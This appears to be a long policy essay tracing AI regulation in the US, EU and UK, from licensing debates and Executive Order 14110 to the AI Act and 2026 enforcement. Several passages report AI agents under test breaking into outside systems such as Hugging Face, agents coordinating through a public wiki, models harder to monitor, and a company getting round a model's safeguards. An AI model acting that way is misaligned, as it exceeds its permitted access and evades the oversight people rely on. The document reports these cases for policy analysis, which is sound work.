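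Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of AI instead of licensing its development. They could require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, and they could inspect the riskiest connections and protect obvious targets such as machines that print DNA. He argued that a model can't cause harm until someone uses it, so developing one can't be harmful. The incidents of 2026, in which models under test got into outside organisations' systems, weaken this argument. Testing is a kind of use, but it happens inside the company before release, so a law about products and customers would miss it.

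### What the companies did when laws were in prospect

OpenAI's record seems to weigh against the idea that the leading companies wanted licences to keep out rivals. Companies with that aim should have supported binding rules when legislators began to write them. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk under the AI Act. A week after the Senate hearing, Altman said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the law, though he soon took this back.

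Altman's positions were compatible in principle, since he wanted licences for future systems and light treatment for existing ones. But this meant he supported strict rules mainly where they would not yet burden OpenAI. In May 2025 he told the Senate he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) called this "worlds away" from his testimony two years earlier.

Microsoft was more consistent, at least in 2023. In June, it presented its proposal for licensed data centres to European readers in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023). After Blumenthal and Hawley published their outline, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* said the outline embraced many of the company's own principles.

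Altman's later conduct counts against the theory that he had a settled plan to use licences against competitors, but it gives little support to the view that he was a disinterested advocate. He may have changed his position partly because Washington had become much more worried about losing to China. Legislators would be safest judging a proposal by its text and by how its backers respond to the next bill.

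### From SB 1047 to a federal charter

California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the first major test. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them. It did not require a licence, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

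SB 1047 had a high threshold, covering only the largest and most expensive models, which protected small firms from unfair costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models it didn't cover might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it was signed, while OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

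Congress had passed nothing comparable by December 2026, but members had proposed several ways to stop a dangerous model. Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in June 2026, would require audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.

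Anthropic's draft bill sets a higher bar for intervention. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private text that the company has shared with members of Congress. The bill builds on a framework that covers developers of very large models if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The spending threshold would close the gap in California's revenue test. Developers would publish safety plans, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

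To block a model, the department would have to satisfy all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and near.
- It threatens more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
- A federal judge in Washington, D.C. agrees to halt the model.

No other federal agency could suspend it. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must show that its model is safe enough, and any delay keeps the model off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official must instead find that the model is dangerous, and under Anthropic's draft the official must also persuade a judge while the model may still be in use. Going to court protects against a politically motivated order, but it is a slow way to stop a model that is already spreading.

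The old objection about regulatory capture doesn't apply well to this draft, because small firms would be exempt and nobody would need permission to compete. The draft would benefit large developers by protecting them from the government. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so critics should ask whether the federal rules are stronger than the state rules they would replace.

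Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act comes closest to the licensing ideas of 2023. She released it as a framework on 1 October 2026 and had not yet introduced it as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that Congress would have to authorise any AI company valued at $1 billion or more. A new federal authority would charter smaller ones, and all companies would have to renew their authorisation every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, after tests in isolated government facilities.

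Jayapal's plan directly addresses Howard's worry about concentrated power. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and its board would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. But the objection about fixed costs applies more strongly to her plan than to Altman's, since even a start-up would need a charter. The plan also doesn't define "AI company". Charter fees would fund the new authority, so it would have a financial interest in the firms it oversees.

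Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but The National Law Review reports that they disagree about licensing, charters and liability. President Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. These constraints favour bipartisan proposals, such as the FRONTIER Act, over any that would require developers to get permission first.

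## The United States: from the AI Bill of Rights to Executive Order 14110

Congress passed no general AI law in these years, so the American shift took place mainly in the White House. In October 2022 its science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was about people who lose a job, a loan or medical care because of an automated decision. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed a year later, addressed the same harms as well as threats to national security. It covered the risk that someone might use a very capable model as a weapon, and the risk that the model might escape human control.

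### What the Blueprint protects

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has five principles:

- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- People should have a say in how others use data about them.
- People should know when an organisation is using such a system on them, and why it produced its result.
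- Where appropriate, people should be able to opt out and reach a human who can correct mistakes.

In *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology*, Nelson (2022) presented the AI Bill of Rights as a response to harms that had already happened. She mentioned parents who went to jail after facial recognition misidentified them, and patients who missed an organ transplant because of a biased algorithm.

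The Blueprint's principles cover any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A simple scoring formula would qualify if a landlord used it to reject tenants.

One of its examples is a hiring tool that had learned from a company's mostly male workforce. The tool marked down applications containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". If a software company wanted to sell a tool like this, the Blueprint would expect the following:

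1. The company consults the people whom the tool will affect, and checks its training data for bias.
2. It looks for proxies, meaning details that stand in for sex or race, and removes them or limits their weight.
3. Before selling the tool, it compares the results for different groups. If there is a gap, it tries other versions and chooses the one that does least harm, and if it can't fix the problem it reconsiders the tool.
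4. It lets outsiders evaluate the tool and, where possible, publishes an assessment of its effects.
5. The employer tells applicants about the tool, explains its decisions, offers human review and keeps checking for bias.

The Blueprint, published eight weeks before ChatGPT, is less clear about a new large language model. The model would be covered if an employer used it to rank applicants, but it is unclear whether it would be covered before anyone had put it to use. If it is, the first principle calls for testing before deployment, including for foreseeable uses that the developer didn't intend, and for being willing not to deploy the model. The Blueprint doesn't call for the developer to protect the weights from theft or report to the government.

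A disclaimer describes the Blueprint as non-binding and not government policy. The enforceable requirements came from existing law. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) lists guidance on hiring algorithms that the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued in May 2022 under disability law. An employer whose software unlawfully screened out disabled applicants could be sued with or without the Blueprint.

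### From principles to promises

In January 2023 NIST, the federal standards agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An employer with an AI hiring tool, for example, would make someone responsible for it, work out whom it affects, measure how often it errs and for whom, and deal with the worst problems. Like the Blueprint, the framework has no special category for the largest models.

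By spring 2023, ChatGPT had changed what the White House was worried about. Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had asked the deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, to develop an AI strategy, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those four companies and three others made the voluntary commitments of July 2023.

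Asking companies for promises first was faster than starting with an order. A president can't make new law, so drafting an order that binds companies means finding an existing law to base it on, whereas the companies could agree to a list of promises within weeks. A company that had publicly promised to test for weapons risks and self-replication would also have found it awkward to object to reporting the results under the later order.

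### Who shaped the order

Some of Reed's outside advisers came from outside the field of long-term AI governance. That spring he invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and his colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that Reed had helped set up in 2018. They told him that social media companies had long used AI to manipulate their users' attention.

Ben Buchanan, another White House adviser, came from CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on government documents about his hiring. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, hired Buchanan to help craft the White House's AI policies while working there from March 2021 to June 2022. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month. Open Philanthropy therefore did not pay for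 his government work, although it did pay for the Horizon fellows' work. Buchanan told the newspaper that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

Matheny then became head of RAND. The best-known claim of outside influence on the order concerns RAND, and it rests largely on a Politico report from December 2023. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* summarised Politico as finding that RAND researchers were key influences on the order's requirements. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, gave more detail in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited Politico as reporting that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, on safety and security. RAND's spokesperson mentioned only initial recommendations for some provisions.

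The two accounts are compatible, because a recommendation can take the form of a written draft. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order, and may already have known what was in it. Several of the ideas were also common by then. Anderljung and colleagues, Muehlhauser and GovAI had all publicly called for companies to report large training runs or for governments to track them.

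### Section 4.2

The order instructs federal agencies, and it reaches private companies most directly through section 4.2. That section relies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including a power to collect information. The section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports.

The text in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls the models it is concerned with "dual-use foundation models". These are models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It gives three examples:

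- helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception.

Three of the four dangers in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, are nearly the same as the examples in Executive Order 14110. The order didn't list the fourth, persuasive disinformation, but it required companies to report tests of whether a model could be used to influence events. A model counted as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards.

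Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty to report applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company is planning a language model that will take 3 × 10^26. It has to tell the government about:

- the planned training, and how the company protects it from sophisticated attackers
- who owns and holds the model's weights, and how the company secures them
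- the results of red-teaming, and what the company has done about any problems.

Section 4.2 required the company to report but not to obtain a licence, so it could report that the model helped red-teamers plan a biological attack and then release the model immediately without breaking the order. The section also did not clearly require companies to test. NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming, and until it did, companies had to report the results of any relevant tests they had chosen to run. The company's July promise to test therefore went further than its legal duty.

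For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the order set the threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than for other models. This partly filled the gap that the July paper had left by excluding narrow models. A wide gap remained, because a tool for designing toxic molecules might learn from chemical structures instead of sequences, and the higher threshold would then apply.

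Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The rule covered clusters in a single data centre with fast connections between machines and a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. It applied whatever the cluster's purpose, so officials could learn of a large new site before anyone trained a model there.

The rules on foreign customers had a different legal basis, the president's emergency economic powers, which earlier presidents had used against cyberattacks from abroad. Commerce was to propose a regulation requiring American cloud companies to report any foreigner who used their computers to train a model that could help with cyberattacks. It would also require foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify their customers' identities, including names, means of payment and internet addresses.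 In the meantime, a training run counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster fast enough to be reportable, so a foreign customer could avoid the interim test by using a smaller cluster for longer.

### How much of the order was about civil rights

Section 4.2 takes up less than three of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register. Other sections cover workers, discrimination, patients, students and privacy. The order lists the Blueprint among the steps it builds on, and gives some of the Blueprint's ideas more force.

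The change from voluntary to required practices is clearest in the government's own use of AI. The order told the White House budget office to set minimum practices for federal uses that affect people's rights or safety, drawing on both the Blueprint and NIST's framework. These practices, which agencies could have ignored in 2022, included consulting the public, checking for discrimination, telling people when an agency was using AI, and letting them appeal to a human.

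Executive Order 14110's effect on an AI hiring tool depended on who used it. Federal agencies would have to follow the new minimum practices. Federal contractors would get guidance from the Labor Department on avoiding discrimination, due within a year. Other private employers would get voluntary best practices and remain bound by existing discrimination laws. The order was similarly limited on housing and lending. It directed the housing department to issue guidance on tenant screening, but only "encouraged" some independent regulators to consider acting against biased lending models.

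AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies the order as applying mainly to government. That is right for most of the text, but under section 4.2 Commerce "shall require" companies to hand over information. The civil-rights agenda in American policy also grew in 2023, so national security did not replace it, but the firmest new demand on private companies concerned the largest models. This was partly because employers were already subject to discrimination law, while developers of large language models had no comparable duty to tell anyone what their models could do.

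### Overreach, speech and a weak foundation

Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* recalls that Republicans and industry saw the use of the Defense Production Act as overreach. The Act is best known for ensuring that factories supply the military, and critics could fairly ask how it related to chatbot safety. The order justified its use on the grounds that the government needed to verify that reliable AI would be available for national defence and for protecting critical infrastructure. This justification is stretched, but it is easier to accept for a duty to report than for a ban or a licence. Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on this use of the Act.

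In his letter, Cruz also made a political case that the order would let officials monitor every company even considering an AI model, impose "woke" safety standards, control what Americans could read, and protect established companies. In his charges about monitoring and protecting established companies, he ignored the threshold, which exempted all but a few very large developers. His worry about speech is slightly better founded, because the order's definition of red-teaming includes looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". But section 4.2 gave officials no power to make a company change an output.

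The most accurate objection was that an executive order is a weak basis for regulation. Soon after the signing, experts told TIME that Biden had reached the limits of his powers and that stronger measures would need Congress. Cruz's letter quotes an April 2024 RAND paper that warned a new president could overturn the order and recommended more permanent legislation.

### Revocation and a renamed institute

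Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Because Commerce had 90 days to impose the duties, the reporting rules could have applied for at most about a year. Few if any finished models would have crossed the general reporting threshold in that time, since even Grok 3 came out a month after the revocation. But companies also had to report planned training, so officials may have learned more than the list of released models suggests.

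Revoking Executive Order 14110 didn't automatically cancel everything agencies had done under it. A further order (Federal Register, 2025) directed Trump's advisers to review all policies and regulations that had resulted from Biden's order.

The US AI Safety Institute survived in a changed form. Harris had announced it on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and the government placed it inside NIST, which was already responsible for the guidance on red-teaming. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would still test models for risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Developers still worked with it voluntarily. By May 2026 it had testing agreements with most of the leading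 companies, according to Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). Axios cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that CAISI, which had $15 million, needed $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan.

### Checks before release return

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Officials began to consider checking models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes reports that an early draft of the order would have made the checks compulsory, and that under a later draft the government would have asked for 90 days with each model. Under the order Trump signed on 2 June, the government asks for up to 30 days, and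 companies can decline.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the final text of this order, number 14409. It differs from section 4.2 of Biden's in most respects:

| | Biden's order, section 4.2 (2023) | Trump's order (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | Training compute | A classified test of its cyber abilities |
| What the company does | Must report to the government | May give the government access |
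| When | From the planning stage | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, influence, loss of control | Cyberattacks |
| Who is in charge | Commerce Department | National Security Agency, with the Treasury and Homeland Security |

Because the test is secret, a developer can't work out for itself whether the 2026 order applies to its model, though it can ask. The order contains nothing about hiring tools, discrimination or privacy.

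The order also disclaims any intention to create a licence, but that clause applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and officials still had powers under other laws. Axios reports that Amazon found a way around the safeguards of an Anthropic model that summer, which eventually led the government to impose export controls on Anthropic. Releasing a model on the internet generally gives foreigners access to it, so export controls can also delay a domestic release. According to Axios, both Anthropic and OpenAI then got the government's go-ahead before releasing their latest models widely. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision.

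An unnamed source told Axios that the controls on Anthropic might have been unnecessary if the government and industry had agreed beforehand on how serious a safeguard failure must be to justify them. Biden's order might have helped, because it required companies to report test results on such failures and directed NIST to write guidance. But it contained no severity scale, and nobody can know whether NIST would have produced one.

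Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that taking part may become nearly compulsory in practice, since a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny from security agencies. Londoño made a related criticism, that officials could use their say over who gets early access to punish companies they were in conflict with. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. Biden's reporting rules drew complaints of overreach, but they used a published compute threshold, which leaves officials less room to single out companies because every company knows in advance which models are covered.

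The 2023 concern about foreign customers has also returned. Biden's order had sought reports on foreigners who rented computing power from American cloud companies and their resellers, but only for training runs larger than any known at the time. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole through which Chinese developers had rented computing power on restricted chips in data centres abroad (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

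## The European Union: adding general-purpose models to the AI Act

The EU's rules for large models are part of a statute, the AI Act, so they are harder to undo than Biden's reporting rules, which President Trump cancelled by signing an order. The European Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, did not include the rules for large models.

### A law about uses

The draft classified AI systems by the risk of their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specified. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as recruitment, credit scoring and safety components of products. People had to be told when they were talking to a chatbot, and almost all other systems faced no new requirements. The provider, roughly the company that sells the system under its own name, was responsible for meeting most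 of the requirements.

Suppose an American company trains a large language model, and a small firm in Lyon adapts it to advise patients on symptoms and treatment. The draft imposes few or no obligations on the American company, because it specified no particular purpose for the model. Since the Lyon firm specified a medical purpose, its chatbot probably counts as a medical device and therefore as high-risk. The firm must then manage the risks, show that the training data were suitable, document how the system works and arrange for human oversight.

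But the Lyon firm has never seen most of the training data. If the model tends to invent drug doses, the firm can add filters and warnings, but only the American company can retrain the original model.

### Amendments before ChatGPT

Member governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, whose presidency rotates every six months. Slovenia held it in late 2021 and at first proposed to keep general-purpose AI outside the Act. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) describes a new article, dated 29 November, that excluded general-purpose AI unless someone combined it with a high-risk application. Whoever did so would have carried all the duties. The reasoning was that a system able to translate, answer questions or recognise speech has no intended purpose in the Act's sense.

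France then took over the presidency, and on 13 May 2022 it reversed this. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the French text covered general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their providers some of the duties, so that firms along the supply chain would share responsibility fairly. The Czech presidency kept these systems in scope. In September, BSA, a software trade association, objected to including them at all.

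The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. Providers of general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had decided how these should apply. A provider could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. A firm that wanted the model for a high-risk medical product, for example, would then have to find another.

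### Parliament's foundation models

The European Parliament went further in its June 2023 amendments, which Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets beside the Commission's and Council's texts. Parliament's Article 28b applied to foundation models regardless of how they were used. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts, and to register their models in an EU database. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have had to guard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

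France put general-purpose AI on the agenda six months before ChatGPT's release. The release plausibly explains why Parliament moved from covering systems that might be put to a high-risk use to covering every foundation model, and why it added clauses on generated content and copyright. But the evidence is mostly timing. Parliament would have had to respond to the Council's text anyway, and researchers had been writing since 2021 about the defects that products inherit from foundation models.

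### The revolt of November 2023

Negotiators from the three institutions then worked on a tiered scheme, with stricter rules for more powerful models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that the talks had made progress before Germany, France and Italy turned against the scheme in November and put the whole Act at risk.

The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation", under which companies would have to adopt codes of conduct. According to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, companies would publish data sheets with technical information, the results of bias studies and intended uses. Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) added that companies that broke a code would initially face no penalties.

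Germany, France and Italy argued that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology", according to a Reuters report quoted in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. That is a fair reading of the Act's 2021 design. Like Howard in his case against licences, the three governments saw the risk in how people use a model.

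This objection has two good replies. The Lyon firm can't repair a model it didn't make, so a law that places every duty on the firm demands the impossible. Rules for particular uses also miss some of the worst dangers, as Anderljung and colleagues had argued in July. The objection is stronger for less capable models, and the final Act largely accepts it for them, requiring little more than paperwork. The Act still regulates the most capable models according to risk, but it infers that risk from their capabilities instead of their use.

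### The two tiers

The Spanish presidency was still looking for a compromise among ambassadors on 1 December, a few days before the final talks, as Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models* reported. The deal of 8 December kept binding rules for models and divided them into two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model, the Act's name for roughly the same class as foundation models, must:

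- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content.

A provider whose model has "systemic risk" must also:

- evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
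- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties on the general list unless the model has systemic risk. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from the last days of the negotiations, contained a similar exemption.

A model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will, but may argue that the model is still not a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, after weighing factors such as its test results and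 number of users. The Act's definition is closer to the "novelty" definition of frontier AI than to the "danger" one, though the fixed threshold keeps an old model in the tier after better ones appear.

In the medical example, the American company must now explain its model to the Lyon firm and, if the model is in the upper tier, test it. The Lyon firm remains responsible for the chatbot. The general-purpose duties, which were added late to support the high-risk rules, have applied since August 2025. The high-risk duties for products such as medical devices will apply three years later, in August 2028, because an amending law postponed them, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

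### Who got what they wanted

The Future of Life Institute had been asking legislators to cover general-purpose systems since 2021. The French text included much of what it wanted, but France's stated reason was fairness between firms, which any company that adapted other people's models also had reason to want. The match between the institute's requests and the outcome is therefore weak evidence that the requests influenced it. No version of the Act included the pause called for in the letter that the institute organised in March 2023.

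There is a stronger case that Mistral, a French developer, and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha had influence. Taylor Wessing attributed the three governments' change of position to pressure from their domestic AI companies, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022. The two companies did not get the result they wanted, since the Act contains binding duties and fines, but they did get some concessions. The Act lets companies use a code of practice to show that they comply, exempts open models below the upper tier from some paperwork, and leaves a year between the first duties and the first possible fines. Others, including academics who share their models, also wanted some of these concessions.

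Large American firms failed to keep general-purpose AI out of the law. OpenAI and others had more success with a narrower request in 2022, that such systems not count as inherently high-risk. The firms had another chance to influence the rules when experts drafted the code of practice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* summarises an investigation in which two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded that the firms had helped to weaken the code. Nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model providers were American companies, while some 350 others had less opportunity to take part. Google, however, complained that other groups heavily outnumbered developers. The invitations show that the companies had privileged access but not which parts of the code changed because of it, and a code for model providers was always going to involve the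 companies that make most of the models.

### The code and the Commission's powers

The code appeared on 10 July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last applying only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it obeys the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, and Meta refused in 2025.

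According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to address dangers including biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. All but the last are very close to the four dangers in the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which shows the influence of the frontier debate. That paper's definition left out threats to fundamental rights.

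Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can escalate from demanding documents to evaluating a model itself, and then to ordering changes or restricting the model's sale, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A further regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how providers must give evaluators access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The office is small for this work, with 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety before enforcement began, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

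The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two groups. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. A good part of the first enforcement effort therefore concerned copyright, an issue that entered the Act through Parliament.

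### The first incident reports

The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the Hugging Face break-in by 23 July 2026, and that a Commission spokesman described their cooperation as good. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI for failing to report the break-in until 2 August.

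In a later case, between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had OpenAI's report, but would not say when it had arrived. Outsiders would need that date, and the date OpenAI found out, to judge whether the delay was undue. On another incident, known as "RubyGems", a spokesperson told Euractiv for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had been in contact with the AI Office but had filed no formal report.

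It is uncertain whether it had to report the incident, because the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. The Act's definition focuses on outcomes such as deaths, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. An agent that gets into a stranger's server and does little there may not qualify, even if the episode is an alarming sign of what could happen next. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

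Some lawyers say the AI Act's research exemption covers testing before release, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act is still a law about products, even after the additions of 2023, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face this summer were being tested. The exemption fits the unreleased model in that test better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the lawyers are right, Parliament and the Council extended the law to models but left out the testing stage, when the break-in happened.

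Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, but it used the word loosely. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that the first steps are always requests for information and that investigations were also possible. On 6 November the Commission had sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. It also asked how they had changed their practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

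Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, three civil-society groups identified a wider weakness, which is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results independently.

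## The United Kingdom: from light regulation to the Frontier AI Taskforce

The British government had two AI policies by the end of 2023. The older one left AI to existing regulators and involved no new law. Under the newer one, the state hired researchers to investigate catastrophic risks and test the most capable models. From early 2023 the same department ran both.

### Existing regulators and no new law

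The UK government had written about catastrophic AI risk before ChatGPT was released. Its *National AI Strategy*, published in 2021, said that the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a machine whose aims differ from those its makers intended. The strategy also committed the government to assessing such risks and finding out how much technical expertise it had.

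The government's plans for regulation dealt with more ordinary problems. Britain had no law written specifically for AI, so laws on data protection, equality and other subjects applied to it piecemeal. In July 2022, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. The department wanted to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology, through general principles without legal force that each regulator would interpret for its own sector. Regulators would try guidance and voluntary measures first, and would concentrate on high risks instead of "hypothetical" ones. Nearly every catastrophic risk from AI was hypothetical then, so this approach gave regulators little reason to work on them.

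A new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over the subject and published a white paper on 29 March 2023, a week after the open letter calling for a pause. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) has five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have it put right.

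DSIT did not want a new AI regulator or, at first, any legislation, though it expected Parliament to later require regulators to take the principles into account. It argued that the risks of AI depend on how it is used. For example, a chatbot poses very different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice.

Regulating AI by sector works less well for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the danger isn't confined to one sector. DSIT planned a central team to monitor risks that no single regulator covered, including "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". The team could recommend a remedy, such as widening a regulator's remit, but the white paper gave it no power over developers.

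### The Taskforce changes its purpose

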